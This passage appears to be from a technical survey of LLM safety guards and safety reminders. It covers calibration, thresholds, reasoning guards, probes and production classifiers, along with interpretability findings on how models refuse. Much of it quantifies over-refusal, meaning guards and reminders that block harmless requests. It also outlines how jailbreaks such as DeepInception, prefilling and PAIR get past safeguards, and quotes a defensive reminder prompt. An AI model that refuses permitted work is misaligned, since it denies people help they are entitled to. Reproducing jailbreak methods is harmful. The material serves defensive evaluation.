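In an ablation, the 4-billion-parameter guard trained without the third label has an F1 of 71.1% on ToxicChat, between strict mode's 66.2% and loose mode's 80.9%. On Aegis, its F1 is 86.1%, between strict mode's 90.9% and loose mode's 75.3%. The ablation doesn't test the two-label guard at a stricter and a looser threshold, so it can't show that the third label works better than moving the threshold.

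### How a verdict becomes a score

Shieldstral's score comes from the raw scores, called logits, of its two possible answers. The same formula works for guards that answer "safe" or "unsafe", once developers discard the logits of all other tokens. The result depends only on the difference between the two logits:

d = z_unsafe − z_safe

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The score is 0.5 when d is 0 and 0.95 when d is 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is unsafe whenever d is positive.

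A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the text is harmful only if the guard is well calibrated. When a well-calibrated guard gives verdicts with 95% confidence, 95% of them are right. Confidence is the probability of the chosen verdict, so a score of 0.05 is a "safe" verdict with 95% confidence.

### Overconfident guards

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 test sets. They sorted each guard's verdicts into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

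ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, and N is the total. If a guard gave 100 verdicts, each with 95% confidence, and 80 were right, its ECE would be 15%.

For the six guards that judge prompts, average expected calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. All nine guards judge replies, where the averages ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. WildGuard and the Llama Guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were also poorly calibrated, but the researchers don't class them as overconfident.

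The Llama Guards' confident errors were mostly harmful prompts they failed to flag. At its standard threshold, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest and 50.0% of those in ToxicChat, and falsely flagged 4.4% and 5.0% of the harmless ones.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the 43% false-positive rate that Huang and colleagues found for the same guard. Even if Llama Guard 3 had flagged every prompt in their mix from outside WildGuardTest and ToxicChat, its overall false-positive rate would be about 34%, or about 41% if the mix included WildGuardTest's harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues probably ran the guard with a different prompt, or converted its output into verdicts in a way that produced more flags.

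Calibration error is a poor indicator of over-refusal. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked general-purpose models but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama 3.1 8B falsely flagged 85% of harmless items. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, so averaging the two hides the errors that matter for over-refusal.

### Why temperature scaling can't change a verdict

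Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same positive number T, which developers choose to fit a set of labelled examples:

s_T = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

With T above 1, every score moves towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. But dividing d by a positive number never changes its sign, so every score stays on the same side of 0.5. A guard with two labels and a threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the same verdicts, including the same false flags.

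At any other threshold, temperature scaling can change some verdicts. At a threshold of 0.9, a text with a score of 0.95 is judged unsafe, but T = 2 lowers its score to 0.82, so the verdict becomes safe. Raising the threshold to 0.988 without scaling has the same effect. Scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the trade-off between false flags and misses doesn't change. A developer who sets the threshold by counting false flags on real traffic gets the same verdicts with or without scaling.

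Contextual calibration corrects a bias in the guard's prompt. Developers give the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and record its score s₀. They then divide the probability of each label by its probability for the blank input and rescale the results:

s_C = (s / s₀) / (s / s₀ + (1 − s) / (1 − s₀))

The corrected score is above 0.5 exactly when s is greater than s₀, so the method moves the threshold from 0.5 to s₀. In terms of logits, temperature scaling divides d, while contextual calibration subtracts the blank input's d from it, which can change the sign of d.

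Llama Guard 3 gives a blank input a score of 0.095. A request with a score of 0.20 would normally pass, but contextual calibration raises its score to 0.70, which changes the verdict to unsafe.

The table gives the average calibration error on prompts before and after each method. Liu and colleagues chose T using XSTest and applied it to all the test sets.

| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
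|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

Temperature scaling helped more when T was chosen on data similar to the test data. On WildGuardTest, choosing T on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data reduced Llama Guard 3's calibration error from 20.5% to 16.4%, while choosing it on XSTest reduced the error only to 20.4%. *Safety-Flag* chose T on examples from the same pool as its test items, and the calibration error of general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The scaling changed no verdicts, so Llama 3.1 still flagged 85% of harmless items.

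Contextual calibration often increased calibration error on replies, raising MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 33.3%. On prompts, it reduced the average error for every guard except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts because it needs no labelled examples. The new thresholds are a reason for caution, and this table shows them next to the calibration error on ToxicChat, which is mostly harmless, and on HarmBench, which is entirely harmful.

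| Guard | New threshold | ToxicChat, before | ToxicChat, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 11.0% | 7.4% | 68.1% | 65.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 15.9% | 22.8% | 30.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 14.5% | 21.7% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.706 | 20.5% | 9.5% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.469 | 8.2% | 9.2% | 59.4% | 58.5% |
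| WildGuard | 0.005 | 19.8% | 39.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

Contextual calibration lowers the threshold for five of the six guards, so those five flag at least as many texts as before. This improves calibration on HarmBench, where every flag is correct, and usually worsens it on ToxicChat. The first Llama Guard is an exception, perhaps because it flagged few prompts before calibration. It missed 53% of ToxicChat's harmful prompts and flagged only 1.4% of the harmless ones. Two of the seven prompt sets in the average contain only harmful prompts, so the average favours a lower threshold.

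Aegis Defensive is the only guard for which contextual calibration should reduce over-refusal. It gives a blank message a score of 0.706, so it flags that message at a threshold of 0.5. Its prompt and training bias it towards "unsafe" even without any user input, and calibration removes that bias by raising the threshold.

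## Model size, architecture and written reasoning

Moving a threshold trades false flags for misses. A different architecture, a larger model or written reasoning might reduce both. Developers have credited each with improving guard models, but few published comparisons change only one of the three.

### Four ways to compute a verdict

An encoder with a classification head reads the whole text in one pass, and every token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The encoder condenses the text into a list of numbers, and the head multiplies this list by learned weights to produce one raw score per label rather than written text.

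A generative guard such as Llama Guard processes text from left to right, so each token draws only on earlier ones. Like a chat model, it then predicts the next token, and the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" give the verdict.

A reasoning guard is a generative guard that writes an explanation before the label. For an input x, reasoning r and label y:

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

When a guard model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, the label depends on that reasoning as well as the request. The reasoning could therefore correct a label that would otherwise be wrong, or introduce a new error.

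A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the main model, which the main model computes anyway. The simplest kind is linear:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are learned weights. A probe adds almost no computation, but developers need access to the main model's internals and probably have to retrain the probe when they replace that model.

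### LeanGuard: the same model with and without reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports the clearest ablation of written reasoning. Its training data came from *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 127,000 labelled examples from existing datasets and used GPT-4o to write an explanation for each.

Na trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small generative model, on the explanations and labels, and a fresh copy on the labels alone, using the same examples, optimiser and training schedule. Na repeated the comparison with T5, an older model, and trained an encoder called LeanGuard on the labels.

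The table gives the average F1 over three tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting harmful replies and recognising refusals. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90% |

Reasoning had no measurable effect on Llama's score and lowered T5's by seven points. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence, because that model may have had particular trouble generating long text. LeanGuard scored highest, but its base model is newer than the others, so Na claims only that a small encoder is good enough, not that encoders are better.

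Two further measurements suggest that reasoning added so little because the guard reaches a verdict early and then writes a justification for it. When Na sampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the reasoning guard's activations at the moment of the verdict and applied it to earlier moments. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. The probe result is stronger evidence than the majority vote, because useful reasoning could also reach the same verdict every time.

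LeanGuard's F1 of 82.90% doesn't show how many harmless prompts it flags, and Na reports no false-positive rate for it on XSTest's safe questions or a similar set. The closest figure is recall at a 1% false-positive rate, where LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

This gap probably arises because a reasoning guard's label nearly always follows from what it has just written, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning wrongly leads to "harmful" for 5% of harmless requests, all with scores above 0.99. To reduce false flags to 1%, developers would need a threshold above 0.99, and would lose many correct flags with similar scores. LeanGuard and the reasoning guard also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. However, *Reasoning's Razor* found a similar loss of recall within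 one classifier, so reasoning probably explains much of the gap.

The main result comes from one training corpus, one pass through the data and a fairly small model. Na extends the conclusion to 3 billion parameters, but the comparison at that size is between GuardReasoner's 3B version and the encoder, not a label-only version of the same model. Na also expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps or rules that combine, which most current test sets don't require.

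### Why GuardReasoner's ablation found a gain

Liu, Gao and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with a similar comparison. They trained two versions of Llama models at three sizes, one on labels only and the other on the explanations. They then trained each reasoning model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones on examples where it had given both. The table gives average F1 over the same three tasks.

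| Size | Labels only | With reasoning | With reasoning and further stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 74.71% | 81.01% | 81.98% |
| 3B | 72.74% | 81.94% | 82.61% |
| 8B | 67.48% | 83.34% | 84.04% |

Each row keeps the base model and size fixed and uses the same source examples, so the design is sound. But the label-only results are suspicious because they get worse as the model gets larger. The 8B model scored 78.89% overall when the team trained it on labels from WildGuard's data alone, which make up about two-thirds of the examples. Adding the other datasets lowered that score by 11 points and its F1 on recognising refusals from 87.65% to 56.57%, so something apparently went wrong in training on the mixed labels.

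Na's label-only version of the 1B model scored 81.42% on the same corpus, within 0.6 points of the finished GuardReasoner. Most of the apparent gain from reasoning at that size therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. Na didn't retrain the 8B model, so reasoning could account for some of its larger gain.

Reasoning raised the 8B model's average output from 17 to 260 tokens and its time per request from 13.9 to 35.8 milliseconds. Na's estimate that a reasoning guard needs about 100 times LeanGuard's computation is probably too high, because the formula counts a full pass over the input for every new token, while generative models normally store and reuse earlier computations.

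The explanations can still help people check labels. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three annotators to review GuardReasoner's apparent errors alongside its explanations. Their corrections to the labels raised the 8B model's F1 on prompts from 81.09% to 89.92%. Some of its apparent false flags may therefore have been correct, but the procedure favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators read its explanations and reviewed only its apparent errors.

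### ARBITER and LR-Guard

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard that reasons in a way that seems well suited to requests with trigger words. It writes the most plausible harmless reading of a request, then the most plausible harmful one, then a short comparison. For the question about killing a Python process, the harmless reading would be that the user wants to end a program.

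The version trained on WildGuard's data falsely flagged 12 of XSTest's 250 safe questions (4.80%) and missed 6 of the 200 unsafe ones (3.00%). The paper doesn't run the same test on a label-only version, so we can't tell whether reasoning caused the low false-positive rate. The training data could also have caused it, because it contains hard negatives modelled on XSTest.

The paper includes an ablation on other test sets, which uses Llama 3.1 8B as the base model throughout and also varies the training loss. Ordinary training averages the loss over every output token, so a long explanation can outweigh a one-word label. ARBITER's loss averages each part of the output separately and gives the reasoning one-tenth of the label's weight. The table shows F1 averaged over the nine combinations of three training sets and three test sets.

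| Reasoning before the label | Ordinary loss | ARBITER's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | Not tested |
| Simple reasoning | 69.7% | 78.9% |
| Harmless and harmful readings | 73.4% | 79.9% |

Both kinds of reasoning made the guard worse with the ordinary loss. With the new loss, ARBITER scored 1.6 points higher than the label-only guard. But the new loss might have improved the label-only guard too, since that guard also writes formatting and the phrases that justify its verdict. Without a result for the label-only guard trained with the new loss, the gain can't be credited to reasoning.

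Changing ARBITER's training data had a much larger effect on false flags. On the harmless prompts in AEGIS 2.0, an NVIDIA safety dataset, the version trained on WildGuard's data had a false-positive rate of 38.45%, compared with 13.48% for the version trained on AEGIS 2.0. Both versions had the same base model, size and form of reasoning. The AEGIS-trained version also missed more harmful prompts (13.98% against 7.84%), so part of its lower false-positive rate comes from flagging fewer prompts overall.

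ARBITER's successor, LR-Guard, doesn't write out its reasoning (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). It adds 32 learned tokens to the end of each request: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for comparing the two. Llama 3.1 8B processes them all in one pass. Training pushes the activations at these positions towards those that ARBITER produces when it writes the corresponding text.

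LR-Guard falsely flagged 10 (4.00%) of XSTest's safe questions and ARBITER flagged 12, a difference that could easily be chance. On harmless prompts written in the style of attacks, LR-Guard's false-positive rate was slightly higher than ARBITER's, at 9.05% against 7.62%.

LR-Guard performed about as well as ARBITER with the same base model and labelled data. When handling requests one at a time, LR-Guard took 0.5 seconds per request, while ARBITER took 9.8. This agrees with Na's finding that a guard doesn't need to write its reasoning before each verdict. However, ARBITER's reasoning influenced LR-Guard's training, and the paper includes no version trained without it.

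Islam and colleagues also replaced the activations at the 32 positions with those from another request. When the other request had the opposite label, LR-Guard's confidence in the correct verdict generally fell. The added tokens therefore influence the verdict, but the result doesn't show that LR-Guard uses them to compare two readings, because any tokens placed after a request could carry information about whether it is harmful.

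### Does a larger guard make fewer false flags?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the guards it built for Claude, provides the most direct evidence on size. It compares classifiers of different sizes at equal robustness to attacks, so a larger classifier can't appear better just by flagging less. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions.

Difficult questions caused most of the false positives. Anthropic's classifiers falsely flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder questions written by experts. The paper attributes the higher rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, and the results by model size support this.

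ARBITER's results suggest that model size matters most on unfamiliar data. When Islam and colleagues trained and tested on WildGuard's data, the 3B version had an F1 of 89.04% and the 8B version 88.87%. When they trained on ToxicChat and tested on AEGIS 2.0, the 3B version scored 60.20% and the 8B version 80.06%. The two base models come from different Llama releases, so size may not explain the whole gap, and F1 doesn't show how much of the gap came from false flags.

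In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters as filters for prompt injection. The test included 50 harmless questions about security and software containing words such as "password", "ignore" and "override". The four models with at least 4 billion parameters flagged none of these questions. Delaunay doesn't make this claim about the 0.8B model.

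Zero false flags on 50 prompts does not rule out a false-positive rate of several percent. The 95% confidence interval for each model's rate runs from 0% to 7.1%, and a filter with a true rate of 5% would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none. The smallest model would have to flag at least six of the 50 to differ statistically significantly from a model that flagged none.

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of size. All five models have Qwen3.5 bases, but three companies trained them with their own methods. The fairest comparison for the 0.8B model is with the 4B model from the same series. Even a clear difference between those two would only be shown for prompt injection, and might not apply to guards that detect violence or fraud.

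### Reading the main model's activations

An input guard has to judge a request without knowing how the main model will respond. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, call this the root cause of over-refusal. Their alternative, OutGuard, predicts whether the main model's reply will be harmful, and works with models that accept images as well as text.

OutGuard is a more elaborate probe, and its training labels describe replies instead of requests. If the main model refuses a harmful request or answers it with a warning, the example counts as safe. Only a harmful reply counts as unsafe. At each layer of the main model, OutGuard combines the activations h₁ to h_N of the reply's N tokens into a weighted average:

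z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N

A small network learns to set the weights a₁ to a_N, which add up to 1, so that a few harmful tokens can dominate a long, mostly harmless reply. A linear classifier then turns z into a score. The layers that performed best on validation data vote on the verdict.

Li and Zhan report that OutGuard matches the safety of existing guards with far less over-refusal. Part of this difference may come from their definition of over-refusal, which also includes blocking a harmful request that the main model would have refused or answered with a warning. If the main model would have refused, the user gets a refusal either way. A better test is their set of XSTest questions paired with generated images. They found that existing input guards substantially increased refusals by the main model, LLaVA 1.6, on this set.

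Calling this the "root cause" is too strong, however, because better training data reduced false flags in the experiments by Karne and in *InjecGuard*, even though those guards still received only the input. The question about the Python process is harmless whatever the reply, so a guard can classify it correctly from the question alone. Information about the reply should help more with ambiguous requests, such as a question about a poison that the main model would answer with safety advice. To measure this benefit, researchers could train the same classifier twice on the same activations, once with labels for the requests and once with labels for the replies.

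It is also unclear how early OutGuard can decide. Li and Zhan describe a decision before the reply is complete, but their formula uses the activations of every token in the reply. If OutGuard needs all of them, it works more like an output guard and can't save the compute used to write the reply.

### Two-stage guards and production traffic

Running a strong guard on every request takes a lot of compute, so some companies first screen requests with a guard that needs less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. A probe decides requests that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a language model that needs more compute judges those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the language model and so uses more compute. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, the probe passes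 about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Anthropic uses a related design, in which a linear probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes on only what it flags. In the second stage, a classifier reads the request and reply together. If the system blocks only what both stages flag, the false-positive rate is a product:

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here f₁ is the share of harmless requests that the probe flags, and f₂ is the share of those that the second stage also flags. With f₁ = 5% and f₂ = 4% (invented figures), the system blocks 0.2% of harmless requests. Recall multiplies in the same way. If the probe catches 95% of harmful requests and the second stage confirms 90% of those, recall is 85.5%. The probe needs a low threshold because the second stage only checks requests that the probe flags.

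The second stage corrects fewer false flags if it reacts to the same words as the probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's later paper, the second stage also averages the probe's logit with the classifier's, so a confident mistake by the probe can outweigh a correct but less confident classifier. For example, if the probe gives a harmless request a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the average is 1, which still means "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.

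The best available figure from production is for Anthropic's 2025 system, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. *Exstill* reports that the system reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Adding the guards caused the 0.38-point rise, which amounts to 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. If 0.1% of requests (1,000 per million) were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 2,800 of those refusals would have affected harmless requests.

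To compare systems, the 2026 paper sets each one's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, attacks succeeded less often against the best linear probe than against a very small separate classifier, and only slightly more often than against a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. A probe can therefore be a strong first stage at a low refusal rate.

The 0.1% was a setting chosen on a public dataset, so comparing it with the 0.38-point rise on Claude.ai doesn't show that the newer system refuses less. A chemistry company couldn't use either figure to predict its own refusal rate, because the 2025 classifiers refused little ordinary traffic but flagged about a quarter of GPQA's chemistry questions.

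## Why a safety reminder changes what a model does

A safety reminder changes how the main model responds to requests, whereas a hard gate decides which requests reach it. Developers can add a reminder without retraining anything. Reminders usually make a model refuse more harmful requests, and often more harmless ones too. Research on models' internal activations partly explains this effect.

### Self-Reminder

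Xie, Yi and colleagues introduced the best-known reminder, Self-Reminder, in their 2023 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. Self-Reminder places the user's request between two instructions to behave responsibly. It is meant to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) gives the reminder's wording, with "ChatGPT" changed to "AI" to suit any model. The system prompt begins "You should be a responsible AI and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and instructs the model to answer the user responsibly. The same warning, introduced by "Remember", follows the request. The method adds both instructions to every request.

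Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested Self-Reminder on three models with 100 harmful instructions. GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Even without the reminder, no instruction succeeded when sent without a jailbreak, so the reminder could lower the success rate only for jailbreaks. The table shows the success rate without and with Self-Reminder.

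| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 49% → 5% | 63% → 11% | 86% → 0% |
| Prefilling | 41% → 14% | 56% → 32% | – |
| PAIR | 88% → 48% | 99% → 97% | 98% → 74% |
| Adaptive attack | 90% → 82% | 99% → 96% | 63% → 36% |

DeepInception wraps the request in a fixed template of nested stories, and the reminder stopped most of these attacks. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant reply. PAIR and the adaptive attack keep revising the prompt until it works, and Self-Reminder hardly protected Qwen against them. An attacker who can keep revising can presumably find wording that succeeds despite the reminder.

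The reminder changed Llama's and Qwen's accuracy on three reasoning tests by at most about two percentage points. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on GPQA fell from 61.8% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have refused questions about chemistry and biology or answered in the wrong format, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

Yeo and colleagues also measured refusals on XSTest's 250 safe questions. Their method, Intent-FT, trains a model to write down the intention behind a request before answering it. It was the only defence that reduced refusals for both Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, so Self-Reminder didn't reduce them for at least one of the two models. Intention Analysis, which prompts a model without this training to infer the intention and then answer safely, increased refusals. Yeo and colleagues think its repeated safety reminders encourage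 excessive caution about questions such as "How can I smash my exam next week". That is plausible, but Intention Analysis also changes the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reminders.

### Harmful and harmless requests both move towards refusal

A safety reminder could help a model notice that a request is harmful. It could also make the model more likely to refuse requests it already represents as harmful. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared these two explanations in eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters.

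The researchers generated 100 pairs of "How to" questions, each with one harmful and one harmless question. Both questions in a pair used the same verb, such as capturing a person and capturing moments with a camera. The two groups also had nearly the same average length, so the models could not separate them by format, length or verb. The researchers ran each question without a safety prompt and with three different ones, sampling 20 replies each time.

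For every question, the researchers recorded the model's top-layer activations at the last input token. They reduced these thousands of numbers to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably increase the separation.

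The safety prompts moved harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more often. This movement was especially clear for harmful questions. The table shows how Llama 2's official safety prompt affected the replies.

| Model | Harmful, answered: no prompt | Harmful, answered: with prompt | Harmless, refused: no prompt | Harmless, refused: with prompt |
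|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Code Llama | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Orca 2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Mistral 0.2 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

On average, the prompt reduced the share of harmful questions answered from 37% to 5% and raised the share of harmless questions refused from 1.4% to 7.9%. These are shares of questions, not of individual replies, so a harmless question may have counted as refused if only one of its 20 replies was a refusal.

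The reminder helped Llama 2 and Code Llama least, and both had already had extensive safety training. Llama 2 answered no harmful questions with or without the reminder, but it refused 17 more of the 100 harmless questions with it. Adding a reminder to an already cautious model may do little except increase over-refusal.

A simple calculation shows why moving both groups has this effect. Suppose a model's probability of refusing depends on a score f:

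probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

In an invented example, a reminder adds 2 to every request's score. A harmful request at −0.5 moves to 1.5, and its probability of refusal rises from 38% to 82%. A plainly harmless request at −4 moves to −2, and its probability rises only from 2% to 12%. A harmless request with alarming words might start at −1 and move to 1, which would raise its probability from 27% to 73%. The reminder acts much like a lower threshold on a guard, and the wrongful refusals it adds fall mostly on borderline harmless requests.

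The size of the shift depends on the reminder's wording. A shortened version of the Llama 2 prompt raised Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions to 10%, compared with 21% for the full prompt. However, Mistral 0.1 answered 55% of harmful questions with the shortened prompt, compared with 20% with the full one.

The study's evidence about activations is mostly visual and correlational. The researchers didn't shift the activations directly to see whether refusals followed. Their harmful questions were also plainly worded, so a reminder might still help a model recognise a disguised request.

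### Training a prompt to move the groups apart

Zheng and colleagues used their findings to design a prompt that moves harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), starts with an ordinary safety prompt and converts its tokens into embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent them. Training then adjusts those numbers but leaves the model itself unchanged.

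The researchers first fit a formula that predicts refusal from a request's activations x. The function g reduces the activations to four dimensions, and the weights w give the direction in which refusal becomes more likely:

f(x) = w · g(x) + b

For each request, they compare this score under the trained prompt with its score under the original prompt. The difference is Δ, and σ is the formula that converts a score into a probability:

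loss on a harmful request = −log σ(Δ)

loss on a harmless request = −log(1 − σ(Δ))

If the new prompt raises the score of a harmful request by 2, the loss on that request is 0.13. The same increase on a harmless request gives a loss of 2.13. With equal numbers of both, the average loss is 1.13, which is worse than the 0.69 from leaving every score unchanged. Raising harmful requests by 2 and lowering harmless ones by 2 gives an average of 0.13. Training therefore favours moving the two groups' scores apart over shifting both in the same direction.

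Another term in the loss helps the model keep distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. A third discourages changes to the activations outside the four dimensions, because losing the information there could make the model's replies worse.

Starting from the Llama 2 safety prompt, DRO reduced the share of requests answered on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, from 10.3% to 1.4%. Zheng and colleagues report no loss of general performance on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The AdvBench result alone doesn't show that the groups moved apart, because making the model more likely to refuse every request would also have lowered that figure. Refusal rates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a better test.

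DRO also requires access to the model's internals. The trained prompt is a list of numbers with no exact equivalent in words, so a company that uses a model through a text-only interface can't add it.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a model recognise harm and which produce a refusal in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, a separate paper from the one on safety judges' policy wording. They studied transformers, which process text through a series of layers, each containing two modules. Attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's activations separately.

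Both modules work by adding numbers to a running total called the residual stream. If x is the total entering a layer, a is the attention module's update and m is the MLP's update, then:

after attention = x + a

after the MLP = x + a + m

This lets researchers study each update separately. To measure recognition of harm, Weng and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell harmful from harmless requests using only one module's update, and they report the probe's AUROC. A high AUROC shows that the update contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

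The measure of refusal starts by converting the residual stream at a given point into a logit z for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does when it chooses its next token. The researchers then compare eight words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", with eight typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here":

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z_refusal) − log Σ exp(z_compliance)

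Refusal writing is the change in this evidence when a module adds its update:

refusal writing = refusal evidence after the update − refusal evidence before it

An update could push every request towards refusal, so the researchers calculate its harm-selective refusal writing by subtracting its average effect on harmless requests from its average effect on harmful ones. If an MLP adds an average of 3 to the refusal evidence for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, it scores 2 on this measure.

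They applied both measures to 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the same model after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In all 36 models, harm was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates, especially in the early layers. In all 18 post-trained models, the MLPs contributed more than attention to harm-selective refusal writing.

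In all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened the MLPs' refusal writing, which is how strongly they turn the difference between harmful and harmless requests into evidence for a refusal. The base models' activations already distinguished the two kinds of request, and post-training didn't systematically improve this recognition.

Much of this writing happens late in the network. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of positive MLP refusal writing before post-training and 64% afterwards. However, these measurements used different prompt formats for the base and post-trained models. When the researchers gave six pairs of models identical inputs, refusal writing still increased in all six, but the last quarter's share rose in only two. The evidence is therefore stronger for an increase in refusal writing than for a shift to later layers.

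### Transplanting the recognition signal

To test whether recognition affects refusal writing, Weng and colleagues paired 100 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure. They copied attention updates from selected layers while a model processed the harmful request, and inserted them while it processed the harmless one. They then repeated the insertion while resetting the MLP updates in selected later layers to their original values. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless requests each model refused, with written reasoning switched off.

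| Model | No change | Attention updates from harmful request | Same swap, MLP updates reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three of the four models, all except Qwen3.5, the transplanted updates made the model refuse more harmless requests, and resetting the later MLPs removed most of the increase. This is direct evidence that an internal signal from a harmful request can cause an over-refusal even when the text is harmless. With reasoning switched on, the transplant changed the number of refusals by no more than two in any of the three models tested.

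Resetting any later module might have had a similar effect, so the researchers also reset attention updates in the same layers as the MLPs. On 50 separate pairs, resetting the MLPs removed between 27% and 83% of the change in refusal evidence, depending on the model, while resetting attention removed at most 19%. Resetting randomly chosen sets of later MLPs also removed between 30% and 84% of the change. The MLPs seem to matter, but those that add refusal evidence aren't confined to the few layers the researchers selected.

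Among XSTest's safe questions, those that a model refused had higher recognition scores, on average, than those it answered, and typically stronger refusal writing. Their recognition scores were still lower than those of plainly harmful requests, so a weak signal of harm can apparently be enough for an over-refusal.

### Do reminders work through this pathway?

A reminder may strengthen the MLPs' refusal writing, but this is an inference, because Weng and colleagues measure recognition and refusal writing before they add any reminder, and their transplant experiment doesn't include one.

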